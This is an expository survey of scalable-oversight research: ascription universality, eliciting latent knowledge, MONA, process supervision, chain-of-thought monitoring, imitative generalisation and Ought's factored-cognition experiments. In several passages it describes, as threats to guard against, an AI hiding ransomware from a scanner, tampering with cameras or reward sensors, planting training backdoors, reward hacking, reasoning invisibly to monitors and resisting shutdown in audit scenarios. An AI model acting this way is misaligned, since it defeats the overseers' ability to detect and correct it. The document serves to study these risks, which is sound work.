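Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, proposed a condition called ascription universality to define how much an overseer needs to know to be able to correct whatever the model has learned. Roughly, a question-answering system A is universal if it is better informed than any computation C that is simple enough compared with A. A might be an HCH tree or an overseer assisted by AI copies, and C might be a neural network together with the process that trained it.

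The definition first needs a way to say what A and C each believe. A's beliefs are whatever it says when asked, such as that there are "probably" infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). C may not be able to answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to it. One method assumes that C is trying to achieve something and works out what it would have to believe. For example, a chess program's moves may imply that it believes a pawn is worth three extra turns. Another method looks at how C's output depends on the facts. If a program prints 1 for the number 113,327 and would have printed 0 if the number were not prime, one can say that the program knows the number is prime.

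Different methods ascribe different beliefs to the same computation, and A has to be better informed than every set of beliefs that a reasonable method ascribes. A method is reasonable if it doesn't do the difficult computation itself. For instance, a method would be unreasonable if it tested a number for primality and then credited the result to a pocket calculator that had only displayed the number.

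Next, Christiano defines what it means to be better informed. It can't mean being more accurate about every quantity, because even someone who learns a true fact will usually revise a few estimates in the wrong direction. He therefore compares the two sets of beliefs from the point of view of a third party, here called the evaluator. Write 𝔼 for the evaluator's expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to C. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

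𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Φ stands for a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "A's estimate of X is about x and C's is about y". The left side is the value the evaluator expects X to have after learning Φ. The right side is what the evaluator then expects A's estimate to be. If the two sides are always equal, the evaluator adopts A's estimate, and hearing C's as well makes no difference. A "nice" Φ is simple to define and depends on approximate values of a limited number of beliefs. Christiano included this restriction to avoid paradoxes in which a quantity refers to beliefs about itself.

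In the prime number example, let X be 1 if 113,327 is prime and 0 if it isn't, and suppose the evaluator knows that the program C is almost always right. If A uses only the fact that about 9% of numbers around this size are prime, its estimate is 0.09. An evaluator who sees both estimates will trust C's and expect X to be about 0.99. The left side of the equation is then 0.99 and the right side is 0.09, so A does not dominate C.

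Now suppose A splits the question up. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which for 113,327 is about 336.6. There are 67 primes up to that point, so A asks 67 copies to each check whether a different one divides 113,327. None does, so A answers 1. An evaluator who trusts the arithmetic will also expect X to be 1, regardless of what C printed. A has therefore passed the test for one quantity and one piece of information, but to dominate C it would have to pass for every quantity and every piece of information.

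This case is easy because people know a method for testing primes. Christiano was more interested in a computation that searches through simple programs, finds one that labels a set of training images correctly, and runs it on a new image. The program's accuracy on the training images is a good reason to trust it, even if nobody can explain how it works. A universal overseer therefore has to know everything the program's heuristics imply about the new image, however alien those heuristics are.

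No fixed A could dominate every computation, since there is always a more complicated one. Christiano therefore writes A[C] for a version of A whose resources depend on C. In the idealized version, the resources depend only on C's complexity, and A can optimize perfectly. He hoped to show, for example, that a perfectly optimized form of HCH with a budget of *kn* dominates the same form with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k* greater than 1. In the practical version, A has a limited ability to optimize but can use C as a hint. An overseer might study a record of C's computation or look up individual examples from its training data.

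A family of systems A[·] is ascription universal if, for every C, the beliefs of A[C] dominate every set of beliefs that a reasonable method ascribes to C. The definition depends on the evaluator and on the language in which A answers. If amplification had this property and *k* were small, it would do much to meet the second condition for matching the benchmark, because the overseer could, with modest extra resources, learn whatever the benchmark's networks had learned. The property would also help with safety, because if C proposed a computer design with a working hidden backdoor, A[C] would know about the backdoor.

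### What Christiano left unproved

Christiano did not prove that HCH or any other scheme is universal. He did not expect even the idealized schemes to be universal if the people in them could receive arbitrary inputs, because strange inputs might make those people behave badly. Restricting the inputs makes the people safer but also takes away some of their knowledge. He thought that no practical scheme was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

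The definition also relies on the word "reasonable", which has no formal meaning, and on an evaluator. A commenter pointed out that if the evaluator thinks of a random number, the equation fails for that number unless A also knows it. Christiano regarded the dependence on an evaluator as a flaw that a better definition would remove. He worried much more about computations that "just work" than about an AI that designs new methods of reasoning. He was tentatively optimistic about the second case because an overseer who understood the AI's reasons for trusting a method could trust it too.

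One commenter on the AlphaGo Zero essay doubted that a safe system could keep up even if amplification itself worked well. Suppose OpenAI would need X years to build an AI with general human-level abilities if it ignored safety. The commenter gave a 5% chance that a safe system trained by amplification would take at most 2X years, a 30% chance that it would take at most 10X, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100X. These guesses assume that distillation uses only supervised learning that people can trust. They rest on the more general argument that developers who can use any model and training method will tend to get better results than developers who can use only the ones they know to be safe.

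Christiano argues that developers can use the same data to train the AI that makes plans and the AI that helps supervise it. Anyone who expects the supervisor to fall behind should therefore explain why only the planner would generalize to new situations.

Christiano himself helped develop a possible explanation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and could fool its owners by tampering with the camera. They assume, for the sake of argument, that amplification or a similar method can safely train AI assistants to do science and explain their findings to people. Even then, they argue, the assistants might not be able to teach people everything the guarding AI has learned while using a competitive amount of compute. The guarding AI learned through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its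 errors, while people change their minds through arguments, experiments and observations. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to acquire the same knowledge with the same effort. For example, training a network to explain why a protein folds into a certain shape may take far more compute than training one only to predict the shape.

In 2018, Christiano presented the second condition as a research problem that amplification had a chance of solving. By 2021, his emphasis had changed, and he thought the most serious difficulties would arise even if amplification worked as intended. He and his co-authors were looking for a method that would work in every case they could think of, so they rejected a proposal if they found a plausible counterexample. They did not argue that amplification is bound to fall short, and they still recommended pushing it as far as possible in practice.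 They also hoped that people might understand a trained network by studying it directly, which could take much less work than rediscovering its knowledge through science.

In the three researchers' counterexample, a group of people and AI assistants might eventually learn everything that gradient descent had found, but take far too long to compete. They acknowledge that a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can could defeat the counterexample, but they did not see how such an argument would go.

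## Two views that accept a gap

Some researchers assume that an AI rewarded for results will learn things that no overseer could have approved in advance. Some of them think developers should give up those capabilities, at least once AI systems are much more capable than people. Others think developers should keep rewarding results and use separate checks to catch harmful behavior.

### Giving up strategies that people can't foresee

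In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) imagine a spotlight that covers every strategy human experts can understand. AlphaGo went outside it with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Amplification and similar methods try to widen the spotlight. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it will ever cover everything reinforcement learning can find, and they would train the AI to stay inside it.

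In Go, the reward matches exactly what the designers want, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. In most real tasks, the reward only approximates what people want. If a baffling strategy scores well there, the AI may have discovered something valuable, or it may have reached an unfamiliar situation in which the reward is wrong. People can't reliably tell these cases apart, or even notice that they need to. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by spotting it and correcting the reward, which doesn't work on behavior they can't recognize as bad.

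Farquhar and colleagues describe an AI that learns to make money by using a computer and thinks of sending ransomware. A scanner that checks outgoing code would probably catch it. But if engineers also penalize the AI in training when the scanner raises an alarm, the AI may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

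Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful the overseer expects it to be later, but not for what actually follows. Compressing the code would then earn no extra reward, even if the overseer has never thought of the trick, because it doesn't make the step look more useful. The AI can still carry out long plans if the overseer sees the point of each step.

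The method assumes that people can judge one action more easily than a long series, and that a harmful action is usually less dangerous than a harmful plan. Both assumptions are reasonable if the steps are small. But Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman system, and they offer no guarantee. A single step can still deceive the overseer, and a series of steps that each look best could still end in disaster.

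They acknowledge that an AI trained this way won't learn excellent strategies that people can't understand, and that a move like AlphaGo's would be "difficult, if not impossible". It could still outperform people by working faster and on a larger scale, or by inventing a strategy and explaining why it should work. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call accepting this limit "likely a worthwhile trade" for sufficiently superhuman systems. They hope that a broad coalition would support a less ambitious design if people felt confident of still getting the good things they want from AI. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought too weak to do catastrophic harm.

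How much capability is lost depends on what the overseer may use to predict whether a step will be useful. Under the strictest rule that Farquhar and colleagues consider, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task without the AI. They think it will often be better to let the overseer assume that the AI will carry on with the task, since judging a plan is easier than making and executing one. The overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, but traders might correctly bet that a plan will score well without caring how. In the most permissive case, the overseer carries out the whole plan and rewards the step according to what happened, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore choose how much capability to give up, but relying more on real outcomes also gives up some safety.

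Ought, which ran the relay experiment with programming puzzles, made a broader case for process supervision. Its researchers Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued in 2022 that people often trust work before seeing any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought wanted to build AI systems the same way, from steps that people understand and can supervise separately.

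Stuhlmüller and Byun expected process supervision to make AI more useful for some tasks. It is hard to train an AI on the effects of a policy over several decades, because the results arrive too late. Results are plentiful for tasks such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations, so training on results alone would improve those abilities first. This is a good reason to want process supervision for long-term questions, but it doesn't show that an AI trained that way would answer them well.

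They conceded that where results are easy to measure, training the whole system on results can almost always do better on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. They thought this disadvantage was acceptable because AI would probably turn out well if most systems relied largely on process supervision, with a little training on results. They also expected people to switch to process supervision for the most important uses if early advanced systems caused trouble and process supervision worked well enough by then.

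They also hoped that a process-supervised system would protect its own structure by rejecting changes that made its parts harder to understand. One reader doubted that its owners would allow this, since there would be strong pressure to accept any change that improved results. The reader thought cost was a better reason to expect separate parts to survive. For example, the maker of a robotic arm could buy a general vision network that many companies use, which would be much cheaper than training a complete system for one arm.

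### Rewarding results and checking for harm

Many researchers would rather keep the extra capability. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, which is one reason to think people could still supervise such systems. In the puzzle with 40 yes-or-no choices, for example, checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the rules, far less work than finding a solution. Leike finds the same pattern in less formal work. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working.

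His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper takes its authors perhaps 1,000 hours, while its four reviewers together spend about 12. Even so, two committees judging the same paper agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can also agree because they share a mistake.

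AI can make evaluation even easier. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike notes that confirming a bug in a program after another model has pointed it out takes much less work than finding it unaided.

Leike accepts that the principle has exceptions. Anyone can write their own signature, but it is hard to tell whether a signature is genuine. An AI that wanted to hide something could look for cases like this. It might plant a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Leike also leaves open whether checking code is easier than writing it when the code is too dangerous to run.

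The principle doesn't by itself favor rewarding results, because Farquhar and colleagues rely on it too. The disagreement is over whether the judge should look at a proposal or at what happened after the AI acted on it. Christiano, discussing Leike's plan in 2023, described this choice as a tradeoff. Judging proposals can easily reduce competitiveness, because the AI will learn things about the consequences that the overseers don't know. If overseers judge results instead, a capable enough AI could score best by seizing control of the sensors or computers that determine its reward. Christiano was more interested than Leike in judging proposals, but he thought neither problem was serious yet and expected real systems to use a mixture of both approaches.

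In mathematics and programming, software can do much of the judging. If a proof checker confirms that every step follows, the theorem is true, and an overseer does not need to understand the proof's strategy. Tests of a program provide less assurance because they cover only some inputs. A program could pass 20 tests by storing the 20 expected answers, or do its job correctly while also doing something harmful. Automatic checking is therefore a very good reason to reward results in formal mathematics and a weaker one in programming. It does not help with tasks such as designing a transit system.

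### Reading the model's reasoning

A separate check could look for signs that a model intends harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) proposes looking in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. When training rewards only the final answer, the model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look good, so an intention to cheat that it has learned to keep out of its answers may still appear in its reasoning. A second AI system can read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that developers can block the action, substitute a safer one or investigate.

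Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful information in the text. Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and for hard enough tasks they have to. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that process each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so to use a conclusion from the last layer in further reasoning, the model has to write it down and read it back. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text.

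This doesn't guarantee that people will understand the text or that it will include the incriminating part. Some harmful actions also need very little reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore argues that developers would have to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing down its reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues also warn that developers could lose this source of information. Extensive training on results might make the reasoning drift away from readable English, and new network designs might let models reason without words. Process supervision could also do damage, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks sound may learn to write such reasoning even when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. *MONA* avoids rewards that depend on later results, while chain-of-thought monitoring works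 best when training leaves the reasoning alone, so a developer may not get the full benefit of both.

Korbak and colleagues think a developer might be right to use process supervision if it greatly improved a model's behavior and made the model's reasoning only slightly less informative. Rohin Shah is a senior author of both their paper and *MONA*. The two positions are compatible if monitoring is enough for today's systems but won't be for much more capable ones.

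### What developers say about their own training

Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe rewarding results and separately checking for harm, though they mix in other kinds of feedback. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rewards came mainly from correct answers and working code. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists human preference data, selected solutions to mathematics problems, and new reinforcement learning techniques that can use data on multi-step reasoning and proofs. That description is compatible with rewards for answers, steps or both.

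Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, describes that company's approach in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). As Anthropic scales up reinforcement learning, it tests its models with automated audits. One AI system puts the model in a difficult scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI system judges the transcript. To correct problems, Anthropic has added example responses, new reinforcement learning tasks and artificial data for training the reward model. Leike calls auditing very imperfect but the best measure available. Once people can no longer follow what models do, he expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

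OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes the ability to monitor models as central to the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI has monitored models partly through their chains of thought, but expects this method to become less useful as models grow more intelligent.

Outside observers share OpenAI's concern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored Korbak and colleagues' paper, which asked developers to publish measurements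 of this kind.

Lack of adoption is weak evidence against MONA, because its inventors advised developers to improve monitoring first. When a reader asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked, Shah answered that serious reward hacking was still rare and that no AI company was so competent that he couldn't suggest improvements. But the inventors gave their advice in January 2025, on the assumption that monitoring would work for the time being. If monitoring is getting harder, the case for MONA is stronger now than it was then.

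### Where evidence could decide between them

The choice between these positions depends on several questions that experiments and experience can help answer:

- How much of what AI systems learn from results could an overseer with time and AI assistance have justified beforehand? The more they could have justified, the less developers lose by insisting on approval in advance.
- Can people reconstruct a learned intuition through explicit questions? If they can't, can an overseer safely rely on it anyway because of its track record?
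- How often does a harmful strategy produce a result that looks good to a careful judge? Researchers can measure this on tasks where they know the true quality of the work.
- How much worse do systems perform when training rewards only steps that the overseer approves? The comparison has to use a trustworthy measure of quality, because a system that exploits its reward can score higher while doing worse work.
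- Does written reasoning remain informative as developers train models more heavily on results?
- Does the gap in capability shrink as overseers get better AI assistance, or grow as developers spend more computing power on training?

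## Whether learned intuition can be rebuilt from explicit questions

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a standard hard case for amplification because he often knew an answer without being able to explain how he found it. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu uses him to challenge Christiano's hope that HCH could be ascription universal, meaning better informed than any computation it oversees.

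### Finding an idea and checking it

In a well-known story, a friend gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The numbers on one side of house x add up to the same total as the numbers on the other side. The task is to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on, which solves the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

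The solution in this range is n = 288 and x = 204, which anyone can check by adding up the house numbers on each side to get 20,706. People can also reach it by explicit steps. The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2. Writing a = 2n + 1 and b = 2x turns this into a² − 2b² = 1, so a/b has to be very close to √2. The continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)) generates the best approximations to √2, and one of them, 577/408, gives the answer. Each step is small enough to hand to a different person. But someone has to think of the substitution and recognize the connection to √2, and mathematicians today know to do this because they have studied equations of this kind.

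Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results, and later mathematicians have proved almost all of them correct. Zhu accepts that explicit reasoning can verify such results but sees no reason to think it could reproduce the intuition Ramanujan used to find them. As far as Zhu knows, no mathematician since has reasoned in the same style.

Zhu was less sure that HCH has to reproduce the intuition to be universal. Suppose an AI theorem prover reasons like Ramanujan and gives a new formula a 95% chance of being true. If HCH can prove the formula, it doesn't matter how the prover thought of it. But some proofs take decades, and until then HCH needs another good reason to be as confident as the prover.

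Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the prover, which means working out how and why it works and then reasoning the same way. To understand the prover, people might first need a good theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Christiano hoped that an overseer would need only a modest multiple of the resources of the computation it oversees, but Dai thought the resources needed could easily grow much faster. If the multiple were ten, overseeing a computation of a million steps would take ten million steps. If the number of steps grew with the square of the computation's size, it would take a trillion. Neither of them showed how quickly the resources needed would grow.

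Another commenter suggested a weaker requirement, under which the overseer rejects any computation it can't understand within its budget. This would be safer, but it would lose the insights that make the prover valuable. Dai also noted that under the stronger requirement, where the overseer understands everything a model does, gradient descent is only a slow way for the overseer to write a program, and ordinary programming might be faster. Developers mainly want machine learning for tasks they don't know how to program.

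### Mental steps that nobody can observe

Rafael Harth argues in *Intuition* that intuition is not a special way of thinking. People catch balls and know that 8 × 5 is 40 without observing how their brains do it, but they don't usually call this intuition. They use the word when they can't explain a result afterwards. A mathematician who feels that a conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later will cite the proof from then on, even though the feeling came first.

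Harth thinks this makes things worse for amplification, even though it removes the mystery, because almost all thinking has hidden steps. He calls the operations that a brain performs without conscious supervision "primitives", a term he takes from another researcher. Nobody can split a primitive into questions, because its steps can't be observed. Most people have a primitive for predicting where a ball will land. A professional chess player has primitives that judge how promising a position is, and Ramanujan had one that suggested solutions to certain problems.

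A tree of people must therefore either use the primitives its members already have or help them develop new ones. New primitives usually come from talent and long experience, perhaps thousands of hours, and nobody in the tree works for that long. Developers could start with an expert, but Harth argues that the tree would then have few primitives beyond the expert's.

This argument is strong against HCH, in which the same unchanging person fills every position, but weaker against iterated amplification, because distillation can give the model new primitives. In the puzzle with 40 yes-or-no choices, the model learned to tell immediately whether ten choices could lead to a solution, which the overseer could only find out by searching. The trained model would have an intuition that the overseer lacks, and the overseer would have to decide whether to trust it.

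### Translation and the size of the pieces

In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. One danger he listed in *Prize for probable problems* was that important parts of human thought might be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split up safely. Dai's main example was translation.

A professional translator learns the connotations of words over years of reading and conversation. Dai imagined an overseer who translates better than any machine. The overseer could apply this skill to whole passages, but a long input could contain something that manipulates or confuses them. A more cautious design shows each person only a tiny piece of the input. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a version called meta-execution, which hides the text behind numbered pointers. A worker might see only that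 item 1 is a question that starts with the word in item 2 and continues with the words in item 3, and must ask to see more.

A translator who sees only one word at a time can't use intuition about whole sentences. Dai could think of only one method, which was for workers to imitate the units of a machine translation network, each doing a small calculation and ignoring what the words mean. Christiano thought it would be more sensible for workers to first build up a description of the sentence's meaning and then express that meaning in the other language. To find the meaning, they would try every way of cutting the sentence in two, list plausible meanings for each part, and ask how plausible each combination was.

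Dai's test sentence, about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still, has 20 words, so the workers could first split it in any of 19 places and would then have to split the resulting parts. Christiano sketched how they would reach one reading. He conceded that they would have to go much deeper to find the other reading Dai had in mind, and might need to search a very large collection of text for similar uses.

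Dai objected that this method relies on explicit knowledge of linguistics. In 2018, a network could learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but Dai knew of none that could learn to apply linguistics well enough to translate. Amplification might therefore have to teach the model a harder skill on the way to an easier one. In his similar example from chemistry, a network might learn to predict some property of a molecule, while an overseer who knows physics would turn the question into a quantum mechanics simulation, which is much harder to learn. Christiano agreed that in general the sub-questions can't be much harder to learn than the task itself. But he answered that the overseer doesn't have to use physics, and could use whatever pattern the network had found, even one that nobody can explain.

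Learning from mistakes is also harder in a tree of questions. When a customer complains about a translation, gradient descent can adjust every parameter that contributed to it, but in a tree of questions someone has to find the answer that caused the mistake. If all the workers lack a concept, such as implicature (what a speaker suggests without saying it), they may read the faulty answer and not notice the mistake.

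Translation therefore illustrates Dai's view that amplification could be aligned or state of the art, but not both. Translators need to see whole passages to use their skill, but the protection depends on dividing the work into small pieces. Christiano treated learning from human experts as a separate problem and compared it to using an AI design found in an alien message. He conceded that an AI learning harmful behavior from bad data would be an alignment failure by his own definition, but he thought this problem would exist without AI and was not especially important.

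The translation example is less troubling now that large language models translate well, because they have learned from enormous amounts of text. A developer can start amplification from such a model and treat translating a whole passage as one step. The skill then comes from imitating human writing, and the model also keeps anything undesirable it learned from the same text.

Dividing the work into small pieces may also provide less protection than Dai's dilemma assumes. Eric Langlois, who won part of Christiano's prize, argued that any useful system of this kind could probably carry out arbitrary computations, even if each worker saw only harmless fragments. An attacker might then find an input that makes the whole tree run a harmful program. William Saunders added that workers who see very little may be worse at noticing such an input. If they are right, using very small pieces could make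 the system less skilled without making it safe.

### Searching for knowledge that people can read

In 2020, Christiano proposed learning the prior, a way to extract what an expert learns from many examples without asking anyone to study them all. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version.

In Barnes's example, people have to identify dog breeds they don't know. They have a set of labeled photos in which every husky is standing on snow, and a new, unlabeled set in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary network may learn to answer "husky" whenever the bottom half of a photo is white. This rule works perfectly on the labeled photos but fails on the new ones.

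Imitative generalization searches for written instructions, z, that people can follow. It looks for the z with the highest score:

score(z) = log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the labeled photos. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person following the instructions gives to the correct label y for photo x. The sum covers all the labeled photos. Suppose there are 20, half of them of huskies, and the only question is whether each dog is a husky. With invented numbers and natural logarithms, three possible instructions might score as follows:

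| Instructions | Prior | Probability of each correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | 0.9 | −4.6 − 2.1 = −6.7 |
| If the bottom of the photo is white, it's a husky | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | −11.5 − 2.1 = −13.6 |
| Nothing in the photo indicates the breed | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | −4.6 − 13.9 = −18.5 |

The rule about white pixels fits the photos as well as the sensible rule does, but it is rejected because people find it implausible. The last rule is rejected because it fits the photos badly.

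The full procedure has four steps:

1. People say how plausible they find various instructions, and a model learns to predict their answers.
2. People label photos while assuming that given instructions are correct, and a second model learns to predict these labels.
3. A search uses both models to find the z with the highest score. People keep answering new questions as the search proceeds, so that the models stay accurate.
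4. People follow the best z to label some of the new photos, and a final model learns from them how to label the rest.

The models only have to predict what people would say about cases like those they trained on. People handle the change from snow to grass, because they can read the description of a husky and recognize one anywhere. Each person considers one photo or one set of instructions at a time, so no one has to study all the labeled photos. The search could therefore use billions of examples and still record its results in a form an overseer can use.

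Christiano wanted z to hold far more than one person could read. It might be a library of facts and rules of thumb, and amplification or a debate between two models would bring out the relevant passages. If the library were too long to write, another model could produce any part of it on request.

The method fails if the knowledge is too large to find or can't be put into words. Christiano warned that searching for z might be much harder than training a network directly, and Barnes points out that text provides no gradient to follow. In the basic version, one person reads a few pages of z, and Christiano expected that person to make worse forecasts than someone who had spent years practicing on the examples. This is very close to Harth's objection. Barnes also notes that a breed is probably much harder to describe in words than to teach with pictures, and that looking for features one can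 name may work less well than unconscious pattern recognition. It is even less clear how written instructions could explain protein folding.

Barnes considers letting z be a neural network with written notes on its parts. A note might say that a certain unit detects dogs' ears. A blind person labeling the photos with text alone would need instructions that explain how to find edges from individual pixels. With an annotated network, the person could run the detectors for ears, tails and fur and reason from their outputs. People would also judge whether the notes fit the network's structure. If the supposed husky detector responded only to snow, they would give that z a low prior.

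This lets people leave some steps unexplained, but Barnes doesn't know what notes could give a person access to everything a network knows. *Notes on learning the prior* also treats the representation of this knowledge as the central issue. Christiano later expected z to be about as large as the network's parameters, and thought a competitive z would probably have to look a lot like the network. He acknowledged that the method might then only restate the original problem. Barnes calls the method more a research proposal than an algorithm, which seems right. It explains how an overseer could acquire an expert's intuition if people can express that intuition, but Zhu doubted whether they can.

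### Ought's experiments with people

Ought tested the more basic assumption that people who each see a small part of a problem can solve it together. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines the term as splitting thought into many small, mostly independent tasks.

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes the relay experiment that Wentworth later cited. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers worked on 40 puzzles that combine mathematics and programming. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The volunteers worked in ten-minute turns that added up to 48 hours, and they solved four puzzles.

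That is 12 hours of work for each solution, whereas Goldhaber and Evans expected a player working alone to need between 20 and 90 minutes. But the comparison is harsh, because the players were spread over so many puzzles that the average one received only 72 minutes of work, and only 25 of the 40 had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans also think players might have improved with practice, and they did not run a proper comparison with people working alone.

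One puzzle remained unsolved after 41 players had spent almost seven hours on it. One line of the code contained a mistake, and nobody could understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find it. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and needing the whole turn to read them. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This supports a modest version of factored cognition, in which short turns work once someone has found a good way to split the problem.

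Ought first ran experiments in which people completed a task by splitting it up. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks, so in March 2019 the organization switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers. In a typical game, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the critic's whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to make a wrong answer convincing. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a different judge decided which expert's reply was honest, using the same method.

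These trees also grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by competing, but many of their strategies depended on the rules of the game or on the music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategy full time.

Ought (2020) then tested short, ready-made arguments. A staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The staff member supported the claim with subclaims and the subclaims with quotations. A second person added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if every step passed.

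The data cover 24 true claims, 25 false ones and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones passed, an accuracy of 69%. Arguments with quotations but no subclaims reached 65%, and Ought could not tell whether adding subclaims helped. These figures are probably too high, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data. Two other rules gave 59% and 55%.

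Some errors resemble the problem with translation. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw only these would probably believe the claim. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across the text and didn't fit into a 200-character quotation. Judges also rejected true claims for similar reasons. A critic may show admiration through a whole paragraph of description, although no single sentence conveys it. Ought examined 12 true claims that the judges had wrongly rejected and found that ambiguous or indirect evidence had contributed to six of the errors.

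Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases but did not show that they would. The experiment provides good evidence that people can catch some bad arguments one step at a time. But any careful reader could have judged these claims from the full review, so it provides little evidence about skills that take years to acquire.

### Experiments with language models

Ought also trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to split questions such as "Which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently?" into parts. The system looked up the parts on Google and answered about 30% of such questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, the model's steps matched people's 15% of the time.

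EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, tested factored cognition on nested arithmetic. Mistakes increased as the problems got deeper, because the final answer is correct only if every step is. A model that gets 95% of steps right will get 20 in a row right only about 36% of the time. Taking the majority answer from three independent attempts at each step raises this to about 86%, but takes three times as much computation. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, so a majority vote among them would help less.

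Modern models are far better at each step, so the low scores of these early systems are weak evidence of what a tree of current models could do. Developers now often ask a language model to grade an answer by splitting it into separate claims and checking each against supplied evidence. In the 2026 experiment with safety questions, raters received similar help and often adopted the model's mistakes. Both cases test whether splitting a question makes checking more reliable, but not whether explicit questions can replace a learned intuition, because the models use their own intuitions at every step.

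Researchers could test that directly by taking a skill that one model has learned from results, such as judging Go positions, and building a tree from copies of another model that never learned it. If the tree judged positions as well as the trained model with a similar amount of computation, this would be strong evidence against Zhu and Dai. If it judged them as well but needed a thousand times as much computation, explicit questions could still rebuild the intuition, but a developer who relied on them would probably lose to one who didn't.

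## Relying on heuristics and searches that the overseer cannot read

An overseer who can't reproduce a trained model's intuition by breaking it into explicit questions may still be able to use it. A bank can rely on a fraud detector that none of its staff can explain if its warnings have usually been right. In amplification, the overseer would treat the model's intuitions as one more source of evidence. This approach limits capability if the overseer can't apply the intuitions to new problems, and it is unsafe if they are wrong in cases that nobody can check.

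### A shortcut that doesn't carry over

In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, William Saunders described how alternating rounds of search and distillation could solve longer and longer puzzles, as in the example with 40 yes-or-no choices. Wei Dai answered with a case where the method stalls.

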